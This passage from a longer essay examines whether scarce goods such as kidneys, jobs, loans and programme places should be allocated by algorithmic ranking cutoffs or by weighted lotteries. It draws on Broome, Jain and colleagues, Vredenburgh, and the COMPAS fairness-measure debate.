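No draw could make the chances exactly proportional to the claims. With two goods, the three chances must add up to 2, so the strongest claimant, with 0.6 of the total weight, would need a chance of 1.2. Foster and Hart (2024) state in *Large Deviations Inequalities for Unequal Probability Sampling Without Replacement* that, with *k* goods, exact proportion requires that no one's share of the total weight exceed 1/*k*, which is a half here.

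Even within the limit, drawing round by round doesn't produce proportional chances, because a strong claimant who wins early is out of the later rounds. Yu (2010) proved in *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement* that the chances become more nearly equal as the number of goods increases. If the claims are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and there are two goods, proportional chances would be 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50, but the round-by-round draw gives 0.75, 0.70 and 0.55.

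Foster and Hart describe a different draw that gives each person their target chance by resolving two people's chances at a time. The first two people here have chances of 0.80 and 0.70, which add up to 1.50, so one of them gets a good for certain and the other keeps a chance of 0.50. The person with 0.80 gets the good with probability 0.6, and the person with 0.70 gets it with probability 0.4. Whoever is left with 0.50 then tosses a fair coin for the second good with the third person, who also has 0.50. The first person's total chance is 0.6 + 0.4 × ½, which is 0.80 as intended.

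Both draws meet the order condition and the some-chance condition, so the choice between them is a technicality for anyone who cares only about those. But if fairness requires chances in proportion to claims, the draw that Jain and colleagues use is wrong whenever there are several goods and few claimants. The error shrinks when hundreds of people compete for a handful of places and no claim is unusually strong.

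### A draw around the cutoff

A full weighted lottery can select considerably fewer suitable people than top-k selection. Jain and colleagues measure this loss by *precision*, the share of the selected people who turn out to be what the decision-maker was looking for. For an employer choosing whom to interview, that might be the share it ends up hiring. Top-k selection maximises expected precision if the scores are right, and in their simulations its advantage over the full lottery grew as places became scarcer.

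They also accept Hooker's objection to giving a very weak claim any chance against a very strong one. They would hold a lottery between two patients with survival probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, but not between patients with 0.99 and 0.01. So they propose a *partial lottery*, which gives some goods outright to the people with the strongest claims and holds a weighted draw for the remaining goods among the people whose claims are closest to the cutoff.

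Suppose 1,000 people compete for 250 places. In one version of a partial lottery, the top 125 people get places outright, the next 250 enter a draw for the other 125 places, and the remaining 625 get nothing. Top-k selection would have one cutoff, between the 250th and 251st people, whereas this lottery has two, one between the 125th and 126th and another between the 375th and 376th.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how large the drops are. If claims follow a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the people in the draw have claims between about 0.55 and 0.67. Their chances range from about 47 to 54 percent, because their claims are too similar for the weights to matter much. A claim just above this band guarantees a place and one just below it gives no chance, so the partial lottery has replaced one drop of 100 percentage points with two of a little under 50.

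The partial lottery is better than a single cutoff if small differences in claims shouldn't make huge differences to chances, but the person in 376th place still has the same complaint, half as strong. It also fits Hooker's objection only loosely, because Hooker was worried about claims that differ enormously, while the partial lottery excludes people by rank, however close their claims are to those of the people in the draw. The sharp drops are avoidable. In the lottery in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), for instance, chances rise in a straight line with the score from 0 to 1.

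Jain and colleagues don't say how wide the band should be. Wilson told MIT News that the stakeholders in each allocation should decide this, and that how they should do so is a separate research question.

### Several decision-makers with similar rankings

Jain and colleagues are most concerned about people who are rejected everywhere. They measure this with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects. According to a 2023 report they cite, over 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies bought their hiring tools from a single vendor, HireVue. If every company used the same ranking and took the top quarter, 75 percent of applicants would be rejected everywhere, no matter how many companies they applied to. If each company instead chose a quarter of applicants through its own equal-chance lottery, the share would fall to 56 percent with two companies, 42 percent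 with three and 32 percent with four.

Their simulations lie between these extremes. They created 1,000 people whose claims followed one of five distributions, such as mostly average, mostly weak or mostly strong. Each decision-maker saw every claim with a small random error added. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs. When each decision-maker used the full weighted lottery, the systemic exclusion rate fell substantially for all five distributions.

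Partial lotteries lost much less precision. When claims followed a bell curve and a quarter of people were selected, the best partial lottery that lowered expected precision by 2 percent cut the systemic exclusion rate by more than 20 percent if there were more than two decision-makers. Expected precision fell more than proportionally as randomisation increased, so a little randomisation gave the best trade-off.

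These results show that chance spreads opportunities, but they don't favour weighting people's chances by their claims. For a given number of places, the systemic exclusion rate is lowest under an equal lottery, but an equal lottery fails the order condition. The rate also counts everyone with no offer, including people with very weak claims, and Hooker would say that many of them have no grounds for complaint.

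Jain and colleagues make a similar argument about successive decisions, where success in one round strengthens a person's claim in the next. A patient who gets good treatment early may have a longer life expectancy later, and so score higher for the next scarce treatment. They argue that a lottery then lowers the share of people who never receive anything, if many people begin with similar claims and each success brings a large enough advantage. They don't quantify this case.

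### Unemployment in Switzerland

In practice nobody knows how strong people's claims are, so an organisation has to use a model's predictions instead. Jain and colleagues tried this on a 2003 data set, using the records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland who had received no job-search help or training. They assumed that the longer people would stay unemployed without help, the stronger their claim to it, and that the programmes were meant to reach people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. In the records, 44 percent of people were out of work that long. The models used facts such as age, education, previous job and income to predict who would be, and the programmes had places for a quarter of the people.

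Precision here is the share of places that go to people who would have been out of work for a year. Choosing the quarter of people with the highest predictions gave an average precision of 63.3 percent across three standard kinds of model. An equal lottery would have given about 44 percent, so the models were useful but far from reliable. When the programme gave half its places to the highest scores and drew lots for the rest around the cutoff, as in the example with 250 places, precision fell by 0.8 percentage points, or about eight places in every 1,000.

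They also tried two lotteries that respond to uncertainty in the predictions. For the first, they trained 11 versions of a model, each on half of the training data. People whom all 11 versions placed in the top quarter got a place. People whom only some versions placed there entered a lottery, with their chances weighted by the number of versions that did. For the second, they flagged the fifth of people who least resembled anybody in the training data, and held an equal lottery among them for any places that would have gone to flagged people.

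The table compares these with top-k selection. It shows a draw near the cutoff that randomises the same number of places among the same number of people as the draw based on disagreement between versions.

| Model | Top-k selection | Share of places drawn where versions disagree | Precision, draw where versions disagree | Precision, draw near the cutoff | Precision, draw among flagged people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
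| Logistic regression, a weighted sum of the facts | 63.1% | 14% | 62.9% | 62.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, an average of many decision trees | 64.3% | 32% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 64.0% |
| Single decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions | 62.9% | 74% | 61.5% | 58.9% | 62.2% |

The draw based on disagreement reduced precision less than the draw near the cutoff did for all three models, which suggests that it picked out people for whom the models' predictions really were uncertain. But when there were places for only a tenth of the people, the decision tree's precision fell from 69.5 percent to 68.3 percent with the draw near the cutoff and to 64.6 percent with the draw based on disagreement.

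The lottery among flagged people reduced overall precision only slightly, but it randomised only 1 to 3 percent of the places. With logistic regression, it redistributed 1.2 percent of them and lowered overall precision by 0.4 points, so each redistributed place became roughly 30 percentage points less likely to go to someone who would have been out of work for a year. The model's predictions were apparently fairly accurate for the unusual people it had scored highly. The lottery also gave the other flagged people only a 1 to 4 percent chance of a place, because so few places went into it. Since the draw gave everyone in it an equal chance, it didn't meet the order condition.

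Lotteries again reduced precision slightly and the systemic exclusion rate much more. With decision trees, the lottery based on disagreement gave the best trade-off, but the best method varied with the kind of model and the number of places.

Jain and colleagues suggest that the loss of precision may sometimes be an illusion, because we don't know people's true claims well enough to say that the lottery did worse. Their own results make this hard to accept as a general rule. The losses were often tiny, partly because the predictions weren't very good in the first place, but top-k selection was never less precise than any of the lotteries in these tests. In a second test, which predicted incomes from US census data, top-k selection with logistic regression reached 86.1 percent precision, and a lottery among the least typical fifth of people lowered this to 78.5 percent.

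The estimated loss from using a lottery also depends on measuring it by precision, which reflects the decision-maker's own success. Jain and colleagues chose this standpoint because it is the least favourable to their proposal, since any other view that gives weight to claims would make a lottery look better. In the Swiss case they also assumed that the programme's aim matches people's claims, but elsewhere the two can differ. An employer may want the applicant who will stay longest, which has little to do with who most deserves the job. Precision also doesn't show whether the help worked. Selecting a person who would stay unemployed with or without training counts as a success, while selecting a person whom training would get back to work after two months instead of eleven counts as a failure.

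Instead of using a lottery, organisations could avoid rejecting the same people by using different models, since many models usually fit the data about equally well. But Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, point out that there are more than 3.2 million ways to choose ten people from 25 qualified applicants, and that picking the top scorers under each of a handful of good models produces very few of these selections. They simulated a care programme for which 1,000 hospital patients competed and only those with enough chronic illnesses qualified. Between 10 and 30 percent of the qualified patients, depending on how the researchers generated the models, got no place under any of the hundreds of models that performed about equally well.

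They compared this with a partial lottery based on a single model, which gave three quarters of the places to the patients with the highest scores and drew lots for the rest. The lottery lowered precision by about 1 percent. In three of the four settings in their main results, it varied who got a place more than any way of switching models did. In the fourth, switching between models built from different sets of facts had a slightly larger effect. Randomising near the cutoff is also simpler, because the hospital needs only one model. But most patients' results did not change from one draw to the next, because the lottery allocated only a quarter of the places.

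Jain and colleagues limit their argument to goods for which people compete. They think randomising verdicts would be unfair, because a court should decide each case without comparing defendants. They also deny that the inconsistency of human decision-makers can replace a lottery. Judges disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, but nothing ensures that this gives people chances in line with their claims, and prejudice can concentrate the bad outcomes on the same groups.

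*Fair by chance on the use of algorithms in therapeutic decisions* (2026) extends the idea to medicine. It proposes that when an algorithm estimates how likely patients are to respond to a therapy, each patient should get a chance of receiving it that matches the estimate. It accepts that the therapy may then not go to the patients who would respond best.

### When every cutoff is the same

Jain and colleagues evaluate lotteries mainly by their downsides and by whom they reach. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh asks more directly what is wrong with a cutoff. In *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* (2025), she gives the example of an employer who uses an algorithm to predict how long each applicant would stay and considers only those predicted to stay at least two years. She requires a fair cutoff to give everyone with a claim a chance, and to give chances in proportion to claims, which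 is stricter than the order condition. A cutoff can therefore be fair only if everyone above it has an equally strong claim and everyone below it has none.

Some cutoffs are acceptable. Suppose a country entitles everyone who meets certain educational requirements to a university place. It can use a cutoff to find out who meets them, and an equal lottery to decide who goes to which university.

Most cutoffs fail this test. Computer scientists have often criticised them as arbitrary at the border. If a lender requires a FICO score of 620, on a US credit scale from 300 to 850, some people with 619 will be just as creditworthy as people with 621. Better scores would remove that complaint but not Vredenburgh's objection. Even if the scores were perfect, a person at 619 would have almost as strong a claim as a person at 621 but no chance of a loan.

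Vredenburgh thinks people above the cutoff can complain too. If applicants with scores of 621 and 750 both get a mortgage, the one with the stronger claim had no better chance than the other. She grants that this may look like "a mere philosopher's curiosity", since both got what they wanted, but she thinks that a procedure expresses a view of people's claims and that this one fails to express the difference between them. The complaint seems very weak, because the stronger applicant's chance is already 1 and the lender could answer it only by lowering the other applicant's chance. The case against cutoffs therefore has to rest on the complaints of people below them.

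The argument also has to show that these people have a claim, which is less obvious for a loan than for a kidney. Vredenburgh answers that a claim can be *disjunctive*. On this view, a creditworthy person has a claim to a loan from one bank or another, but not from any particular bank. People can also have claims on a particular employer. An employer that publishes its selection criteria has made a public commitment to people who meet them, and a person in a small town may need the only suitable job there.

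The objection to any single cutoff is weaker if people's claims are disjunctive. A claim against banks in general can still be met after one refusal, because the next bank may use different criteria. The objection becomes serious when all the banks refuse the same people, so Vredenburgh's strongest argument is about criteria that are *highly standardised*, meaning that every decision-maker applies the same ones.

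Vredenburgh asks the reader to imagine having a moderate kidney disease that isn't fatal but makes life much worse. Kidneys are scarce, partly because the government has invested little in transplants. Every hospital gives priority to the most severe cases, so you know that you will never have one of the strongest claims and will never get a kidney. She thinks the judgement that the stronger claim should win is most convincing in a single decision, such as Hooker's case of the life and the little finger, and less convincing when a person with a real but weaker claim loses every time.

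Even a small chance can matter when allocations are repeated. A person who gets a 5 percent chance in each of ten allocations has about a 40 percent chance of winning at least once, compared with zero under the standard rule.

A defender of the ranking can reply that in each of those ten allocations somebody else needed the kidney more. Vredenburgh answers that the criteria for who has the strongest claim are partly arbitrary, in three ways. A society could have built its institutions on any of several equally good principles of justice. Even given its history and values, it could have adopted other equally acceptable rules, such as a different way of classifying how severe a disease is. And officials have to make vague rules exact, which they can do in more than one way. Under another acceptable classification, the patient with moderate kidney disease might have been near the top of the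 list.

Being excluded by an arbitrary rule matters more when the good is important. Vredenburgh holds that people have an equal claim to form and pursue their own plans for life, and that no set of institutions can serve everyone's talents and needs equally well. People whom the existing rules exclude from important goods can therefore object to having no chance, even if nobody has misjudged them.

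But an equal lottery would be unfair to people who have relied on the public rules and studied or saved to meet them. Vredenburgh regards the rules as a kind of promise, which gives those who have met them a stronger claim. To balance the two complaints, she uses a test from contractualism, the view that acceptable principles are those nobody could reasonably reject. People with no chance could reasonably reject the cutoff, and people who had met the rules could reasonably reject the equal lottery. She argues that both groups have weaker objections to a weighted lottery, in which meeting the established rules improves a person's odds but doesn't decide the outcome.

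This adds to Broome's theory because it explains why having no chance matters without relying on our intuitions about cases. However, it supports less than she asks for. The compromise between the two complaints requires that stronger claims have better odds and that weaker ones have some chance, which are the two conditions of Jain and colleagues. It doesn't require the odds to be exactly proportional to the strength of the claims. A lottery with much better odds for stronger claims would also be a compromise, and so would one with nearly equal odds.

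Arbitrary criteria are also a problem for the lottery itself, because an arbitrary classification of kidney disease makes the odds based on it arbitrary too. The lottery helps the patient with moderate disease by softening the effect of the classification, but it doesn't correct the classification. Hospitals could address the problem more directly by using different acceptable classifications, so that a patient who ranks low at one hospital might rank high at another. Vredenburgh is sympathetic to this sort of variety. She also discusses choosing one of several models at random to make the decision, which would give a chance to everyone whom at least one model approves, though probably not in proportion to their claims.

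She concludes only that fairness gives institutions a reason to prefer weighted lotteries to cutoffs, and other reasons can outweigh it. In Broome's example of the dangerous mission, she finds it plausible that the benefits of sending the most skilled person outweigh fairness. When a city allocates kindergarten places, she thinks fairness matters more than efficiency.

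## The case for keeping the ranking

A hospital or an employer can accept Vredenburgh's conclusion and still pick the people with the top scores for other reasons. Defenders of rankings can also deny that the fairness argument applies to them. In Broome's cases, two people have competing claims to one good, while a scoring program produces long lists of scores that may have little to do with anyone's claims.

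### Near ties

Broome's argument is strongest when claims are equal, but scores are rarely equal. Suppose 1,000 patients compete for 250 places in a treatment programme, and their scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. If the algorithm calculates scores to three decimal places, the chance that the last patient accepted and the first rejected have the same score is about one in 200. A hospital that used lotteries only to break ties could therefore keep its ranking and would rarely need a lottery.

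If the program rounds scores to whole numbers, the chance of a tie at the cutoff rises to about nine in ten, although the patients have not changed. Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023), in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, observe that the frequency of ties depends on which differences a health system treats as morally relevant. A system that counts every small gain in healthy life will almost never find two patients equal. The Australian pandemic guidelines they describe sorted patients into only two groups, high priority and low priority, so everyone in the same group tied.

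A defender of the ranking can rely on ties being rare only if a thousandth of a point makes one patient's claim stronger than another's. For most scores, this is hard to believe. If such small differences in score do not reflect differences in claim, top-k selection regularly uses a deterministic rule to choose between people with equal claims.

The philosopher George Sher, whom Vredenburgh quotes, has a more ambitious defence. He thinks that having the strongest claim to a good means that nobody else is entitled to it. If he is right, and if the scores measure claims accurately, top-k selection is fair by definition. But Broome doesn't use the word "claim" in this way, and a definition can't settle whether the people who always lose have a complaint. Vredenburgh thinks they do, because the rules that rank them last are partly arbitrary, so her defence of lotteries extends well beyond ties.

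Extending lotteries that far creates a problem when many people have very small claims. If people have a claim to jobs because jobs help them carry out their life plans, someone with no musical training may have a tiny claim to a place in an orchestra. Suppose ten trained musicians each have a claim of 1, and 1,000 untrained hopefuls each have a claim of 0.01. The hopefuls' claims add up to 10, so a proportional lottery gives one of them the place half the time. Vredenburgh answers that nobody needs a place in an orchestra in particular to have a fair chance in life, and that an organiser may leave out very small claims to protect overall welfare. The second answer brings back a cutoff, though a lower one. Somebody still has to choose it, and the best player below it has no chance.

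Vredenburgh's account of where claims come from also helps the defender of rankings. She has to explain how to divide people into types with stronger and weaker claims without drawing the sharp lines she objects to. She answers that public rules partly create claims, so claims may come in the categories the rules define. But then a hospital that announces in advance that points will decide may have given a patient with 81 points a stronger claim than a patient with 80. Vredenburgh can reply that the patient with 80 may still complain that the rule is arbitrary. That complaint is a reason to give this patient some chance, but it does not show that the two claims are nearly equal.

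### What the score measures

Whether a prediction of survival, job tenure or loan repayment measures a claim depends on what the organisation owes the applicant, and the answer differs from one good to another.

A hospital owes its patients treatment because they need it, and a transplant score often mixes need with other things. *First Come, First Served?* (John and Millum 2020) describes US rules that gave patients points in proportion to their time on the waiting list. Patients who are hard to match also had priority when a suitable kidney became available, because other patients could use many more of the kidneys. This priority makes good use of the kidneys, and it also responds to the need of someone who may wait years for another match. Expected survival doesn't respond to need in this way. Jain and colleagues suggest that a patient's claim might rest on how much longer the patient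 would live, but the sickest patients may benefit least, and so would have the weakest claims on that view.

Waiting time is harder to classify. John and Millum deny that it has any moral weight of its own. They imagine a government that announces it will hand out a scarce flu drug and publish the criteria by the end of the week. People start queuing on Monday, but this doesn't oblige the government to serve them first. Once an organisation has said that waiting will count, however, it should keep that commitment to the people who wait. Time on a kidney list adds to a patient's claim because the hospital promised that it would.

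For a job, Vredenburgh finds the promise in the published selection criteria, and its wording matters even more. If the employer advertises only for a qualified person, every qualified applicant seems to have the same claim, and an equal lottery among them fits the promise better than a ranking. If the employer promises to appoint the best candidate, that candidate has a much stronger claim than the others, and the employer can keep the promise by ranking applicants, as long as the score measures the advertised criteria. A prediction of how long each applicant will stay usually doesn't. Like the special talent in Broome's mission, a long predicted stay may be a reason to choose someone, but it doesn't give them a claim.

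Vredenburgh bases the claim to a loan on people's need for credit to carry out their plans in modern societies. A person who is unlikely to repay may need the money as much as anybody, so the probability of repayment doesn't measure need. It is more plausibly a condition for having a claim at all, since lending to people who can't repay may leave them worse off. In that case the lender owes a loan to everyone who meets the condition and to nobody else, and this is the one kind of cutoff that Vredenburgh accepts. But the probability of repayment rises gradually with credit score, with no jump at 620 that could separate people with a claim from people without one. Since money is divisible, unlike a kidney, a lender who doubts whether to treat an applicant with 619 like one with 621 can offer a slightly smaller loan. This respects a slightly weaker claim more directly than a chance of the full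 amount would.

These cases largely support the objection. If predicted tenure and predicted survival are not claims, Broome's theory gives no reason to set the odds of a lottery by them. But this also counts against the ranking, because an employer who admits that the score doesn't measure claims can no longer say that the top scorer has the strongest one, and has to defend top-k selection by the good it does.

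### The benefits a lottery gives up

That good can be large, and it goes to particular people. If a hospital draws lots for a kidney and a lower-ranked patient wins, the doctors can name the patient who would otherwise have received it. Broome himself thinks that a large enough benefit outweighs fairness, as when a rescuer can save five people instead of one. The two pairs of patients that Jain and colleagues compare help show when a ranking's benefit is large enough to outweigh fairness. The table adds a pair between them. It assumes that each patient's claim equals their probability of surviving with the kidney, and that the patient who does not receive it dies.

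| Survival probabilities | Survivors per 100 kidneys, higher score always wins | Survivors per 100 kidneys, weighted lottery | Chance for the patient with the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 49% |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 25% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 1% |

The lottery loses about one survivor per 100 kidneys both when the patients are almost alike (top row) and when they are almost as different as they could be (bottom row). In the middle row it loses more than 12. In the top row, it keeps nearly an even chance for someone whose claim is nearly as strong, while in the bottom row it keeps only a chance of one in a hundred for the weaker claimant. On Broome's terms, then, the fairness case against the ranking is good when candidates are close together and poor when they are far apart.

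Who gets a job also affects other people. If a hospital hires a less skilled surgeon by lot, its patients are worse off for years. This is like Broome's mission when it has to go perfectly. An employer filling a routine job has much less to lose. The size of the loss is partly an empirical question, and when Jain and colleagues randomised near the cutoff in their Swiss example, it was under one percentage point. An employer that appeals to lost benefits should check how much its score adds.

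Jain and colleagues also address people who care only about the total good. They argue that anyone who agrees it is fairer for a qualified candidate to have a chance can count satisfied claims as part of the total, which a lottery may then raise. This works for someone who already accepts that claims matter, but a utilitarian who doesn't will see only the lost benefit. The dispute then returns to whether Broome was right to separate claims from benefits.

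### Cutoffs, tiebreakers and queues

Even if people close to the cutoff are equal, it doesn't follow that the organisation has to draw lots among them. It needs some impartial way to choose, and an arbitrary cutoff may be as good as any. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrariness in algorithmic decisions is not a moral concern in itself, except in special circumstances. If a cutoff of 620 favours no group and separates equally creditworthy people at random, it does much the same thing as a coin toss. Henning reaches a similar conclusion about picking.

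Vredenburgh doesn't dispute Henning's argument for equal claims, but she replies that it doesn't carry over to unequal claims, where fairness requires the stronger claim to have the better odds. Picking would give people the right odds only by an enormous coincidence. She makes the same point about luck that has already occurred. Suppose ten swimmers reach two islands, three on one and seven on the other, and a rescuer can go to only one. Some philosophers say that a lottery would be redundant because chance has already decided who landed where. Vredenburgh answers that this is plausible only if the swimmers have equal claims. If some had stronger claims, the tide would not have given them correspondingly better odds.

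Her reply protects weighted lotteries but concedes a lot, because the defender of the cutoff can still say that a draw is optional among people whose claims are equal or too close to tell apart. The best reason for a draw in those cases has to come from a different argument.

One possible substitute is a secondary criterion, a factor that counts only when the main ones tie. About half of the 26 US state guidelines for rationing ventilators in the pandemic included tiebreakers, according to a survey that Jølstad and Gustavsson cite. Writers have proposed age, work in health care, order of arrival and lotteries as tiebreakers. The philosopher Victoria Thornton proposed that when two patients need a liver equally and have waited equally long, the one who bears less responsibility for their illness should get it.

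Jølstad and Gustavsson think moral tiebreakers of this kind make little sense. If age matters when two patients tie, it should matter a little when they don't, and the obvious solution is to include it in the main criteria with a small weight. As a tiebreaker, a factor meant to count for very little decides every tie. Ties were bound to be common in the Australian system, so the tiebreaker could have determined who got many of the beds. They also ask how a factor too minor to belong among the main criteria could be important enough to outweigh the reasons for a lottery. And if two patients also match on the tiebreaker, the hospital needs another one, and so on.

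They consider the practical defence that using a doubtful factor only to break ties limits the damage if we have overestimated its importance. They reply that leaving out a factor that does matter will also give some beds to the wrong people. This seems right, and it applies to a program that sorts applicants by score and then by years of experience, so if experience matters, it belongs in the scoring formula. Their argument for a lottery is less secure, because it assumes there is a reason to hold one. They call denying this deeply counterintuitive, but Henning does deny it, so their argument will not persuade him.

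A queue is a stronger rival. John and Millum identify two features that make a coin toss fair. Each candidate is equally likely to win from the allocator's point of view, and no fixed characteristic of the candidates settles the result. A rule such as "choose the name that comes first in the alphabet" may be unpredictable to an allocator who hasn't seen the names, but it keeps favouring the same people, so Andrea will beat Bathsheba every time. The patient-number rule has the same fault, because Ada would beat Ben to every scarce treatment the hospital allocated this way.

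In good conditions, a queue has both features. John and Millum describe a short-staffed hospital that gives each patient a button for non-urgent help, and nurses respond in the order the calls come in. If everyone can press the button easily, no fixed trait gives anyone an advantage. To philosophers who insist on objectively equal odds, John and Millum reply that coin tosses and queues are both ordinary physical events, and that if a coin toss can have objective odds of a half, so can a queue.

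A queue can also start without a list of candidates, which matters when patients arrive one at a time, and it spreads waiting more evenly than a draw does. In one of John and Millum's examples, two people a day begin to need an organ and one organ arrives each day. If the hospital serves people in order, the first six wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If the third and fifth patients swap places, the waits become 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3 days. The average is the same, but some people wait much longer than others who fell ill at about the same time. A draw would often produce swaps like this.

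Real queues are often less fair. *Systemising triage* (2022) points out that the order in which patients reach a hospital depends on how near they live, how mobile they are and what transport and hospitals their area has. Of the pandemic guidelines it compares, only those of the British Medical Association and the Spanish health ministry actively endorsed first come, first served. Thomas et al. describe widely cited recommendations in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that preferred random allocation among patients with similar prognoses. John and Millum accept that queues can favour the privileged, but add that wealth can distort lotteries too. Rich patients in the United States can join organ waiting lists in several places, which improves their chances of a match.

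John and Millum's two features also provide the missing reason to prefer a draw to an arbitrary cutoff. A cutoff between two equally good applicants works like alphabetical order, because the same applicant loses every time the program ranks them. An employer could avoid this without drawing lots by taking the first 50 applicants who reach the required standard, but this queue would be about as fair as people's access to news of the vacancy.

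### Reasons and appeals

A hospital that ranks patients can explain to a patient why they missed out. For example, the patient had 80 points, the cutoff was 81, and the formula gives a set number of points for each year on dialysis. The patient may then discover that the record omits a year, or object that the formula gives too little weight to pain. A hospital that holds a draw cannot give the loser a reason based on their case. It can give Spiekermann's answer, that the odds were fair and the patient could easily have won, but the patient has nothing in the draw itself to correct or dispute. Public ranking rules also let people plan.

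People seem to want such reasons. *What are the views of Quebec and Ontario citizens on the tiebreaker* (2024) reports discussions about allocating the last critical care bed among patients with similar prognoses. One participant accepted a lottery with reservations but wanted "an ethical element for a criterion other than chance alone". Another had been completely against a lottery the week before and was still divided, but now thought it might be the fairest method because everyone would have the same chance. Participants in both provinces found a lottery acceptable as a last resort. A review of public opinion, *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols* (2023), found weak support for random choice, and some people preferred first come, first served.

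Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson (2025) note in *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources for drugs* that many health authorities that decide which drugs to fund follow a framework called "accountability for reasonableness", which requires them to publish the rationale for each decision. They argue that this framework can require lotteries, because an authority that must give relevant reasons must also exclude irrelevant ones, and the relevant reasons are sometimes not enough to settle the decision.

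This can happen without an exact tie. Bond and colleagues compare two drugs. One treats a severe disease in adults, but its effect is uncertain. The other treats a somewhat less severe disease in children, and its effect is better established, but it needs scarce diagnostic tests. Each drug is better in some ways, and there may be no fact that makes one better overall. If an authority scored both drugs and funded the higher scorer, the result would depend on the weights somebody chose for severity and certainty, and equally reasonable weights might reverse it. The authority could explain the result in detail without giving the losing patients a good reason for it.

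Bond and colleagues propose that an authority should settle the clear cases on their merits and hold a lottery among the rest. They doubt that a chance can stand in for a treatment, so they argue from impartiality rather than surrogate satisfaction. Impartiality supports a draw only where reasons don't settle who should be chosen. Their argument is therefore a good one for randomising near a cutoff, but it doesn't support a full weighted lottery in which someone with a clearly weaker case might win.

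People can also appeal a weighted draw, since their odds depend on a score that may be wrong, but a mistake is harder to notice. A patient who misses a cutoff by one point has good reason to check the record, while one who loses a draw at odds of 47 percent will probably assume they were unlucky. Organisations could reduce this problem by telling people their odds, and the grounds for them, before the draw. A successful appeal would still help less than under a ranking, because correcting the patient's odds leads only to another draw.

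### Decisions about one person

Jain and colleagues exclude criminal verdicts from their case for lotteries because a court has to respect each defendant's procedural rights and try to find out whether the accusation is true. Broome's argument for a lottery also doesn't apply to verdicts, because it requires competing claims to a scarce good, and acquitting one defendant doesn't leave fewer acquittals for others.

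The exclusion applies only to a court's verdicts. In an earlier example, Beth could make the comparative complaint that Alex got a shorter sentence for the same crime, but a court can meet it by giving them the same sentence. Suppose instead that a court can send offenders to a treatment programme in place of prison, and that the programme has ten places for thirty suitable offenders. Those places are scarce and indivisible, and nothing Jain and colleagues say about verdicts would rule out allocating them by lottery.

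Defenders of algorithmic cutoffs can use the same distinction outside the courts. A judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending can release any number of defendants on bail, an examiner can pass any number of candidates, and a lender with enough money can approve any number of borrowers. If one of these cutoffs is inaccurate or in the wrong place, the remedy is to judge each person better or move the cutoff. People compete for a scarce good only when accepting one more person means turning someone else away, as it does for kidneys and most jobs. This is true of loans only when the lender's money is limited, and a lender may describe a budget as a standard of creditworthiness. If the required score rises from 620 to 640 in a month when funds are short, applicants with 630 are competing for a scarce good.

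## Whether a deterministic algorithm gives anyone a chance

One could also defend a fixed algorithm on Broome's own terms by arguing that it already gives people with equal claims an equal chance. Sune Holm defended a version of this view in his 2023 article *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness*. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Holm holds that several rival measures of algorithmic fairness, which compare a program's results for different groups of people, are all applications of Broome's account. Holm's critics reply that a group's results are not the chance of any one member. The dispute is about what "chance" means in Broome's principle, and it affects lotteries as well as rankings, because a computer would usually run both.

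### Group rates and individual chances

As Castro recounts in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024), the measures became prominent after a dispute about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether US defendants will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program's *false positive rate*, the share of people without a trait whom a program says have it, was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that its flags had the same *predictive value*, the share of predictions that come true, for both groups. Unless a program predicts perfectly or the trait is equally common in both groups, it can't equalise both the error rates and the predictive values.

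Holm reads all these measures as demands for equal chances. His main example is a program that helps family doctors decide which patients to refer to a specialist for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. If the program misses the same share of sick patients in every group, on Holm's reading all the sick patients have the same chance of a referral. He prefers error rates to predictive values because he thinks a claim rests on facts about a person, such as having the disease, not on a program's prediction.

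Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), set out the argument in two premises. The first is that someone who can't satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, "for practical or epistemic reasons", satisfies fairness by giving equal claimants equal chances. Including epistemic reasons extends the argument to bail, where nothing is scarce but the judge doesn't know which defendants are harmless. Castro and Loi reject the second premise, that equal error rates give equal claimants equal chances.

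Suppose a fixed rule decides which defendants to detain, and it wrongly flags 20 of the 100 who would commit no further crime, a false positive rate of 20 percent. The result depends entirely on each defendant's record, so once the records are complete, each person's chance of being flagged is either 0 or 1. Even if the rule has the same false positive rate in another group, nobody in either group had a 20 percent chance. A program that flagged each harmless person by a random draw with a 20 percent chance would produce about the same rate, so the court's false positive rate isn't enough to tell which kind of program it is using.

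Randomising wouldn't rescue the second premise in general. Castro and Loi point out that a program can achieve parity between men and women, and between Black and white people, while Black women do worse. The 100 harmless defendants could divide like this:

| Group | Harmless defendants | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Black men | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| White women | 25 | 0 | 0% |
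| White men | 25 | 10 | 40% |

The flag rate is 20 percent for women, men, Black people and white people. Even if the flags came from a random draw, each Black woman's risk of being flagged would be about 40 percent, and comparing rates by race alone or sex alone would not reveal it.

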